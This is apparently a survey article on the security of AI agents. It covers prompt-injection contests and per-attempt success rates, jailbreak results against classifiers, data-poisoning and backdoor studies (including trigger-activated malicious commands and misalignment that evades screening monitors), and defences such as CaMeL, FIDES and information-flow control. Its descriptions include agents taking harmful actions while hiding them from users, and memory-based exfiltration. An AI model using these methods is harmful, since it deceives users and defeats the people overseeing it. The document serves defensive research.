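People did even better than the search program. Of the 29 scenarios both attempted, the program succeeded in 69%, while at least one contestant succeeded in every one. The best person who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, so much of the advantage came from having many people with different ideas.

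The attackers had information they might not have in practice. The search program received the filters' confidence scores, and the reinforcement-learning attacker received the method section of each defence's paper. Despite the percentages, a defence can still make individual tries less likely to succeed. In one contest scenario, MELON cut the success rate per submission from 11.1% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on. At that rate, an attacker with only one try will usually fail, though one with hundreds can still succeed.

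The search tests left out defences that commit the agent to a plan before it reads untrusted text. These defences would, by design, have stopped the attack in most of the chosen scenarios.

### A contest with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger contest run by the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attack usually counted as a success only if it made the agent take a harmful action and the agent's answer to the user showed no sign of it.

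Attack success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants eventually succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main contest and against Opus in 13 of them. Successes against each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

The requirement to hide the attack keeps these rates low. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those passed the concealment test. For Opus, about a quarter of such attempts passed, which implies it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of all attempts.

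Attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time when the researchers replayed them on other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much less robust model, worked on Opus. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An operator who switches models after an attack may therefore gain little protection, especially if the attacker practised on a robust model.

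Dziemian and colleagues consider their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually have to guess both. But the contest excluded multi-turn attacks. Gray Swan planned to repeat the contest with new scenarios and the latest models, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds through August 2026.

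### One attempt or two hundred

If each attempt succeeds with probability `p`, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in `n` attempts is:

`P = 1 − (1 − p)^n`

If each attack attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 0.5% per attempt, it is 39%. A developer can therefore make the same model look safe or unsafe by choosing whether to report the success rate per attempt or over many attempts.

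Developers' own results use both ways of counting. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers OpenAI's figures from August 2026, and VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.8 from May 2026. The figures for the older Opus 4.6 come from SuperAlign, a less established site, though VentureBeat likewise reported that persistent attackers got past that model's defences more than half the time.

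| Model and type of attack | Success rate | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, override typed by the user | 0.05% | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, injection through tools | 3.77% | 1 |
| Opus 4.8 in a browser, safeguards off | 31.5% | 1 |
| Opus 4.8 in a browser, safeguards on | 0.5% | 1 |
| Opus 4.6 operating a computer, safeguards off | 17.8% | 1 |
| Opus 4.6 operating a computer, safeguards off | 78.6% | 200 |
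| Opus 4.6 operating a computer, safeguards on | 57.1% | 200 |
| Opus 4.6 coding with terminal tools, safeguards on or off | 0% | 200 |

The formula overestimates the attack success rate for Opus 4.6. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 17.8% per attempt would rise to 79% after eight tries, but the measured rate was about the same after 200. Some scenarios are easy to break and others very hard, so attempts on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. In an extreme case, where one scenario in a hundred always breaks and the rest never do, the rate stays at 1% however often the attacker tries. The formula can also give too low a rate, because attackers learn from failures. Operators should measure the rate after many attempts instead of calculating it.

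The Opus 4.8 results in the table are with reasoning on. With reasoning off and safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments. But Dziemian and colleagues found that Kimi K2 was somewhat more robust with reasoning on, so an operator can't assume that either setting is safer.

More recent announcements mostly compare one model with another. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark.

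Such rankings depend on the test. In June, Anthropic reported in its system card that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded from the same document that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. Both may be right, because Mythos 5 scored between two earlier Claude models on the coding and computer-use safety tests.

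### What classifiers add

Many of the safeguards in these tests are classifiers, which screen the request (input classifiers) or the answer (output classifiers). With both kinds in place, a jailbreak has to get a useful answer out of the main model while making both the request and the answer look harmless. Attackers can do this, but it takes more work.

Attacks on Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded 63 times less often with safeguards on. SC Media reported a similar test of jailbreaks for hacking tasks, in which Anthropic's automated attacker had 400 turns and could go back a step whenever a safeguard blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. The two models differ in other ways, so the classifiers may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic also noted that most of the tasks were simple, and that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more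 realistic ones.

Outsiders can find claims about jailbreaks hard to check. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch, though Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

Lowering an attack's success rate helps more if the operator also acts on failed attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the operator closes an account after three. The attacker then has about a 1.5% chance per account and needs about 46 accounts for a 50% chance of at least one success. Without the limit, the attacker could make all 140 or so attempts from one account. OpenAI combines model refusals and classifiers with later analysis to find misuse, so it can act against attackers the first two layers missed.

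Classifiers use computing time and also stop some legitimate work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when Fable 5's safeguards trigger, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of those requests were harmless. To accommodate security and biology researchers, Anthropic checks who they are. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the public gets Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organizations in those fields can apply to use Mythos, which has the same underlying model.

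Even critics of model-level defence accept that it helps. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unskilled attackers, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that model-level defences can substantially reduce successful attacks. It objects to relying on them without permissions and information-flow rules that still hold when an attack on the model succeeds.

That objection is strongest for prompt injection, because closing accounts doesn't stop an attacker who doesn't need one. If 1,000 agents read the same malicious web page and each has a 0.5% chance of obeying it, about five will, and the attacker has to do the work only once. The operator can block the page after someone reports it, but a user won't know there is anything to report if the agent hides what it did.

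## Corrupted training data and models

A malicious web page can harm people beyond the users whose agents read it if a developer later collects it as training data. In a poisoning attack, someone corrupts a model's training data so that the model later misbehaves. The attacker may no longer be active by then, and every copy of the model has the same fault.

### How outside data gets into a model

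Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection, mostly copied from the public web. In fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of examples, such as good answers to questions. Some operators then keep adjusting it using users' reactions. Many others skip most of this work by downloading weights that someone else has published.

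Anyone who can publish a web page can try to get it into the pretraining data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes two weak points. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and developers download the content later. If a listed domain expires before then, an attacker can buy it and change the content. Wikipedia's official snapshots copy articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can work out to the minute when to edit one. The snapshot keeps the edit even if a volunteer soon reverses it on the site.

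Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate or bribe. Anyone with an account can submit user feedback. Attackers can also corrupt the memory of an agent that saves notes between sessions.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights also gets any fault that someone has put in them. The Taiwanese TechNews article *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports that the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft warn in *Trained to betray* (2026) that poisoned datasets and model files can make coding agents run malicious code. These demonstrations show that such attacks are feasible, but not that they are common.

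### Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot aimed at 18-to-24-year-olds and meant to learn from the people it talked to. It was soon posting racist messages and denying the Holocaust. According to BBC's *Tay*, Microsoft switched it off within 24 hours and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) reports that the company deleted as many as 96,000 tweets.

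Stoica and colleagues used Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of a system that learns from unreliable sources. However, users reportedly got some of the offensive tweets by asking Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Tay wrote others itself, but Microsoft didn't disclose the exact flaw, so outsiders can't tell how much of the behaviour came from training.

Stoica and colleagues also warned that systems are especially vulnerable if their operators periodically retrain them on data from untrustworthy sources. Cursor's coding model learns from users' reactions, so an attacker with many accounts could feed it corrupted data, although the company tests each version before release.

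### General degradation and backdoors

Anyone could see Tay's fault within hours. This kind of poisoning makes a model worse in general or on a whole subject. A backdoor, by contrast, stays dormant until the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary tests don't find it because they don't include the trigger, and a trigger of ten random lower-case letters could be any of 141 trillion strings.

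Making a model misbehave across many topics can require a lot of bad data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied models that become misaligned, giving harmful answers even to questions unrelated to their training. With fine-tuning sets of 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared only after the share of bad examples reached a threshold somewhere between 25% and 75%. A pattern inside the network associated with misalignment was already active at 5%, so developers might be able to detect the problem before it affects the answers. Misalignment can also arise without an attacker. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) attributes some misaligned behaviour to ordinary writing about AI in the pretraining data.

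### The 250-document study

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the data. The documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

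The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Poisoning 0.1% of that data would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, so 250 documents is a realistic number.

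The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

These results don't show that 250 documents are enough to teach a model every kind of harmful behaviour. Producing gibberish is simple to learn, and the researchers measured it straight after pretraining, before the further training that turns a model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues say more complex behaviour might require more data. In another of their tests, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German.

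### Backdoors that survive later training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous behaviour. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then used only clean data to train the models as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. If the attack succeeded, the trigger made the agent download and run a program the attacker had chosen. The table shows how often this happened at least once in 32 tries.

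| Model size | Trigger: a type of ordinary file path | Trigger: a rare string of symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The file path is the more worrying trigger because it can occur in a user's own request, so the attacker doesn't have to plant it there. Without a trigger, the agents issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%, so those tests didn't reveal the attack.

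The poisoned data totaled about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as much as in the 250-document study. Hu and colleagues also tried a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, and the attack still sometimes worked on the largest model. The attacks were more successful on larger models in these tests, but all three models are much smaller than commercial ones, and the trend may not continue.

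Later training removes some backdoors. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted during fine-tuning worked more than 90% of the time until it was deactivated by a round of clean preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the same kind of training only reduced the backdoor's success rate in the largest model from 92.0% to 91.3%. This may be because the first backdoor produced harmful text, which preference training directly discourages, while the second produced a command that the preference data may never have covered. The attackers also acted at different stages, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation.

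Passing a test after retraining is weak evidence that a model is no longer misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that 35 training steps on correct health advice reduced misaligned answers to 0.5%. But in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions only 0.1% of the time, but it was still substantially misaligned on two of the eight questions when the prompt resembled the original coding data.

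### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

In the 250-document study, adding clean data hardly affected the attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where clean data made an attack work. They told one copy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy trained on these lists never answered in German.

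The researchers then added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction. The model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect, and using 20 times as many of them produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

In the poisoned lists, the task and the name always occur together, so the model can't tell which one goes with German. Clarke and colleagues suggest that it mainly links German to the task, which is the larger part of each example. The clean lists contain the same task without German, which leaves only the name. Their simplified model of this is:

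`L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))`

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `L` | How strongly the trait appears when the trigger is present, from 0 to 1 |
| `n_p`, `n_c` | Number of poisoned and clean examples |
| `q` | How closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1 |
| `a`, `c` | How strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger |

With the paper's illustrative values, `a` = 50 and `c` = 1,500, `L` is 0.03 for the 5,000 poisoned lists alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises it to 0.76, while adding unrelated data (`q` = 0) leaves it at 0.03. This is consistent with the experiment, where replacing the clean lists with general instructions eliminated the German answers. The formula doesn't explain why another small model learned the backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

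The same effect occurred with misaligned behaviour, but was smaller. Clarke and colleagues used examples of an assistant exploiting the rules for grading its work, under a prompt that asked for this. A model trained only on those examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt. When 80% of the training examples were clean, the rate was 15.7% under the same prompt, but stayed at about 4.5% under a normal one.

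All of these experiments used small models and data the researchers had constructed, and none tested pretraining. But they undermine the natural precaution of training a trial model on each supplier's data separately, because every batch could pass and the combination could still create a backdoor.

### Screening the data

Developers also screen training data for harmful content. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, asked Claude to write data that would pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production but make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. This was an adaptive attack on one of several defences, and Anthropic never deployed the resulting models. An attacker who posts pages on the web would find this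 harder, because they usually can't practise against the developer's monitor.

Removing visibly bad examples may not help either. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026), models learned from a misaligned teacher model. Before training on the learners' answers, researchers discarded the 15% to 20% that scored worst for alignment or coherence. A Llama model still gave misaligned answers 39.6% of the time, compared with 39.3% without the filter.

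Screening is more promising against cruder attacks. A filter that caught 60% of the 250 documents that worked would have left 100, a number that didn't work, so it might have been enough. False alarms also do much less harm here than in a car, because a developer can usually discard a harmless page without noticing. However, an attacker who expects the filter can publish 1,000 documents, and 400 would get through.

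### Tracing and removing bad data

In 2017, Stoica and colleagues proposed that developers record where each item of data came from, trace bad outcomes to their sources, and replay the training without those sources.

Recording the source of each page in a training set is easier than judging whether the page can be trusted. If web pages average 1,000 tokens, a collection of 260 billion tokens has 260 million pages. Storing 200 bytes for each, enough for an address, a date and a hash, takes 52 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. A hash is a short number computed from the page's content, and in practice any edit changes it. Comparing hashes can show that a page has changed since someone compiled the list, but most pages change for innocent reasons, and the record can't show whether a page's author was honest.

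Finding the decisions that a source influenced is much harder. A system that looks up documents before answering can log which ones it used, but a model's weights contain no such list, because every training example adjusts the same numbers. Researchers can estimate how removing one example would change an output, as Anthropic did in 2023 for models with up to 52 billion parameters. But if an attacker has planted 250 documents, removing any one would probably change almost nothing, while removing 150 could disable the attack. In the experiment with the number lists, the clean lists were as necessary to the backdoor as the poisoned ones, so blaming individual items could mislead the investigator. If the operator knows the trigger and privacy rules allowed it to keep the logs, searching them for the trigger is far more practical.

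The effect of bad training data can be removed exactly from simple models. For example, a spam filter that counts words can subtract the counts that came from fraudulent messages. In a neural network, each adjustment to the weights depends on all the earlier ones, so the effect of the bad data can't be isolated and subtracted. The dependable method is to go back to a copy of the weights saved before the bad data first appeared and train again from there without it.

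Repairing a model trained on poisoned pretraining data can mean retraining it from scratch. By a standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, retraining the largest model in the 250-document study would take about 14,000 hours on one H100 GPU running at 40% of its peak speed, or 14 hours on 1,000 of them. A model that took 10,000 times as much computation would occupy 100,000 GPUs for two months, and its developer would then have to repeat the fine-tuning and safety tests. Few operators would do this on suspicion alone. Methods that need less computation adjust the finished weights to suppress what the model learned, but the operator then has to show that the backdoor has been removed rather than hidden, which is difficult without knowing the trigger.

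Bad data that entered during fine-tuning is easier to remove, unless the operator updates the model constantly. Frequent updates keep a model current, but if a new version is released every five hours, a bad source discovered after 30 days could have affected 144 versions. Users' reactions to those versions would also be suspect.

### What a signature proves

A publisher can digitally sign a dataset or a set of model weights. The signature proves that the holder of a particular key approved the file and that nobody has altered it since. Checking the signature exposes a doctored copy of a well-known model, but an attacker can still publish a poisoned model under a new name and sign it with a valid key.

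A valid signature also does not show that an honest publisher's model is safe. In the attack that Hu and colleagues studied, the developer trains the model, uses clean data at every stage after pretraining, and would sign the backdoored weights in good faith. Signatures and hashes are more useful once someone has discovered the fault, because every operator can then check within minutes whether it is running the affected file.

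## Enforcing limits outside the model

Operators can limit what a model's outputs can do, even though they usually can't prove that the model has no backdoor or predict which email will mislead it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a position paper first released in May 2026 and since revised, argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and have software outside it check every action.

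Operating systems already treat ordinary programs this way. To open a file, a program must go through the kernel, the core of the system, which blocks the request if the program lacks permission. A similar check on an agent works whether an attacker has manipulated the model, the model has made a mistake, or the model is pursuing a goal nobody gave it. Runtime assurance applies the same idea to cars, but a car needs a safe action to fall back on, while an email agent can usually just do nothing.

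Many current agents lack this separation. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four popular agents that run on the user's computer and can install new skills. All four put trusted and untrusted text in a single model context. They also enforced file restrictions at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who takes over that code may also bypass the restrictions.

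### One email agent and one hostile message

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. One of the emails comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address.

The trusted computing base (TCB) consists of the components that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. For this agent, it includes the operating system, the sandbox, the security policy and the reference monitor, which runs outside the model and permits or rejects each requested action according to the policy. The model and the emails are not part of the TCB. A bug anywhere in the TCB can break the guarantee, so designers try to keep the TCB small.

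Least privilege means giving the agent only the permissions its task requires. Here it needs to read the project emails and send one message to the manager. If the model follows the attacker's instructions and tries to send a message to an outside address, the monitor blocks it.

Complete mediation means that the monitor checks every action, including those that don't appear to send data. Suppose the email program displays an image from a web address that the model wrote. To fetch the image, the program sends that address to a server, and the address can contain text from the mailbox. A monitor that checks only the "send email" tool would miss this leak.

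Some tasks do require writing to outsiders, so permissions alone aren't enough. Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them along as the agent uses it. A confidentiality label can list the people who may read an item. When the agent combines several items, only people on every list may read the result:

`readers(summary) = readers(email 1) ∩ readers(email 2) ∩ …`

If Ana and Ben may read one email, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. An integrity label records whether data is trusted, and a summary counts as trusted only if all its sources are. The policy can then forbid sending data to anyone not allowed to read it, and forbid important actions chosen by a model that has processed untrusted text.

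That last rule would also block the user's request, because the model has already read the attacker's email by the time it tries to send the summary. To be useful, the agent has to choose its actions without reading the email.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, does this with two models. The planner sees only the user's request and writes a short program, along these lines:

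```
emails = search_emails("Project X")
summary = ask_reader("Summarize these emails", emails)
send_email(to=manager, text=summary)
```

The reader, a separate model with no tools, reads the emails and returns a value. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks the policy before every tool call. The attacker's email reaches only the reader. It could make the reader return a false or empty summary, but it can't add a line to the program.

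Tracking the source of each value matters when the plan uses untrusted data. If the user asks the agent to send the summary to an address in one of the emails, an attacker might have written that address. Because the interpreter tracks where the address came from, it can block the call or ask the user.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) separated the effects of these two protections using the banking tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Nasr and colleagues had broken other defences. In 97 of 144 pairings of a task and an attack, the attack needed an action that the plan would normally never contain, so a fixed plan generally stops it. In the other 47, the attack could succeed within the plan, for example by changing the account number on a bill that the user wants to pay, so the system has to check the data to stop it.

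A planner can also undo the protection that a fixed plan provides. In one task, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that could carry out any instructions in the file, and two attacks succeeded when CaMeL's policy checks were off.

### Lost tasks and added cost

CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later tests by other researchers found lower success rates. In *DRIFT* (2025), which used the small model GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 30.7% to zero but also cut task success from 48.3% to 35.4%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In the banking tests by Garby and colleagues, turning on the policy checks blocked every attack but halved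 task success to 37.5%.

Each of these papers compared CaMeL with its own system, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the test. The tests also used different models, and a weak model may struggle to write a complete program in advance. The tests therefore gave much more consistent results on CaMeL's security than on how many tasks an operator would lose by using it.

Estimates of the added cost also vary.

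| Test | Measure | Increase over an undefended agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, median task | Input tokens | 2.8 times |
| GPT-4o, median task | Output tokens | 2.7 times |
| GPT-4o-mini, all tasks | Total tokens | 7.4 times |
| Qwen3-max, 200 test cases | Mean time per case | 12.9 times |

The GPT-4o figures come from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) and the GPT-4o-mini figure from *DRIFT*. A median doesn't reflect the overhead of unusually difficult tasks, which may explain part of the difference. In the Qwen test, from *ToolFence* (2026), the mean time rose from 6.3 to 81.7 seconds, largely because CaMeL calls the model repeatedly to write code. ToolFence, the competing design in that paper, took 10.3 seconds. It calls a model to review an action only when the action doesn't match a prepared plan.

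Planning in advance is harder still for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen, because unexpected windows and notices can appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches for many possible situations. Plans averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 on AgentDojo, and the agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

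An attacker can also influence which branch the agent takes. For example, many plans include a step for closing cookie notices, so an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can lead the agent to a malicious website without adding any step to the plan. A policy helps little here because an instruction to click at a certain position doesn't reveal what the click will do. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for browser-only agents that checks the web requests that clicks produce, but Foerster and colleagues note that desktop programs have no equivalent layer to check.

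### FIDES plans one step at a time

FIDES, designed by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the planner choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents.

Sometimes the next step depends on the text, such as when the user wants a calendar entry created if an email proposes a meeting. FIDES can then ask an isolated model a question that it must answer with yes or no. An attacker may be able to change the answer but can't fit an instruction into one word. The AgentDojo tests didn't use this option.

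With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, the researchers counted no successful attacks against either agent. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded a few, which the researchers judged to be harmless or wrongly scored. The agents differed in how many ordinary tasks they could still complete with the checks on.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
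|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed an average of 50% of the tasks across the four groups, compared with 42% for the basic agent with checks and 84% with no protection. In banking and Slack, more than 40% of the tasks require the planner to read some data before it can choose the next step, so hiding the data lowers completion more there than in office work, where the share is 5%. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with checks doubled.

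When an action is blocked, the system can ask the user to approve it instead of ending the task. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) builds on FIDES with an agent that asks for approval only when an action fails a check, and plans its work to avoid such actions. Asking less often also improves security, because people who see too many requests tend to approve them without reading them.

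### Gaps in the tracking

Neither design tracks every flow of information. Suppose a program sets the variable `rich` to true, changes it to false if a bank balance is low, and sends an email if `rich` is still true. CaMeL labels `rich` as secret only if the program changes it. If the balance is high, the program never changes `rich`, so the label stays public and the email goes out. The recipient then knows that the balance is high.

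Garby and colleagues describe this leak and a second one, which arises because the software around CaMeL's interpreter retries blocked programs. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it. To exploit either leak, an attacker would have to get the planner to write a suitable program, which is difficult when the planner never reads the attacker's text. FIDES deliberately ignores information revealed by which branch a program takes.

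To close such gaps, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language in which every value has a label. They proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that information can't escape the tracking unless a program explicitly allows it. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its checks, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

In both failures, the user told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The CaMeL paper had reported a similar case. Labels record where an instruction came from, but they can't show whether it is malicious if the user has already told the agent to follow it.

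### Eleven attacks on real products

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses 11 attacks on agents in real products, and information-flow control failed in all of them. Besides the principles in the email example, the paper uses tamper resistance (an attacker can't alter the trusted computing base, or TCB) and the "human weak link" (designs must account for people who misconfigure a system or approve requests they don't understand).

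| Case | What the attack did | What else failed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Hid private data in a link | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin (exposed ports) | Made the agent's files public | Least privilege |
| Devin (secrets) | Sent out passwords and keys | Least privilege |
| ChatGPT memory | Leaked the user's later conversations | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | Made the agent change its own security settings | Tamper resistance |
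| DeepSeek | Took over a user's account | Complete mediation |
| Terminal tools | Hijacked the user's terminal | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | Copied personal data to an attacker's site | Human weak link |
| Cursor | Leaked credentials after the agent read a malicious ticket | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | Leaked keys through a command that needed no approval | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix | Got an agent to run a command from a web page | Least privilege, human weak link |

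In the ChatGPT case, the Mac app's "Memories" feature stored hidden instructions from a document or website. This feature keeps a user's preferences between conversations, so the instructions remained after the user closed the document. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained their text.

Tamper resistance failed because untrusted text had changed the app's memory, which the app treated as trusted. The app could also contact any server, regardless of the user's request, and private text could leak through an image URL. Blocking the change to the memory would have prevented the lasting effect, and a short list of permitted servers would probably have stopped the leak. The paper's discussion therefore adds least privilege to the failed principles in its summary table. For Cursor, it similarly adds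 complete mediation and tamper resistance.

The cases show how attacks can work, but not how common each weakness is. Ten of the 11 come from the blog of one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, who helped write the earlier report by Christodorescu and colleagues on the same attacks. The claim that the principles could have prevented the attacks was made afterwards and is untested, since nobody rebuilt the products with the missing protections and repeated the attacks.

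### Separating instructions from data

The paper identifies three problems researchers would have to solve before these principles could work reliably for agents in general. One is that a language model reads instructions and data as one stream of tokens. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which a database runs an attacker's text as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. Similarly, processors let the operating system mark areas of memory as holding either data or executable code, but not both.

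Language models have no equivalent mechanism, and researchers haven't settled on exactly what it would have to guarantee. Agents also sometimes need to follow instructions found in data. Web browsers handle a similar problem by restricting what a script may do according to the site it came from. An agent often can't identify the source of an instruction, and has no comparable way to limit the effects of following it.

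Even perfect separation of instructions from data wouldn't stop an attacker from supplying false data. For example, an agent that ignores every instruction in a bill can still pay the wrong account if the bill lists a false account number.

### Turning a request into a policy

A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. The permissions an agent needs depend on what the user asks for. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user tells an agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, saying that the work is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in the comment box, and should have access to nothing else.

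If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions have to change. By then the agent may have read untrusted text, which could influence the new policy. Clearing the agent's memory first would remove this risk, but it would also remove information the agent needs.

A correct policy `P` would give the same verdict as the user's request `N` for every action `a` in every situation `s` that the agent could reach:

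`P permits a in s if and only if N permits a in s`

No program can fully check this condition, because `N` is written in ordinary language. A request not to share sensitive data doesn't define "sensitive", and people may disagree about whether a phone number counts. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests defining such terms beforehand, restricting the language to make checks more reliable, and finding ways to limit how far a policy can depart from the request.

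Existing systems usually ask a language model to translate the request into a policy and don't verify the result, so the monitor may perfectly enforce the wrong policy. Using another model as the monitor doesn't solve the problem either. If that model refuses 99% of forbidden actions, an attacker can look for the other 1%.

A policy also has to account for earlier actions. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, points out that each step in a harmful sequence may be acceptable by itself. An agent may have permission to read a confidential file and to send email, but it shouldn't email someone outside the company after reading the file. Tallam's prototype tracks such events and decides in less than ten microseconds, so the check adds almost no delay. Someone still has to write the rules, and the prototype hasn't yet been tested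 on a live agent benchmark.

### Tracking labels through a model

Ordinary software can track which inputs affect each output. A language model mixes all its inputs, so the only safe assumption at present is that its output depends on everything it read. If an agent reads 19 trusted emails and 1 untrusted email, everything it then writes counts as untrusted. After a few steps, nearly all the data may carry every label, so the policy may block nearly everything.

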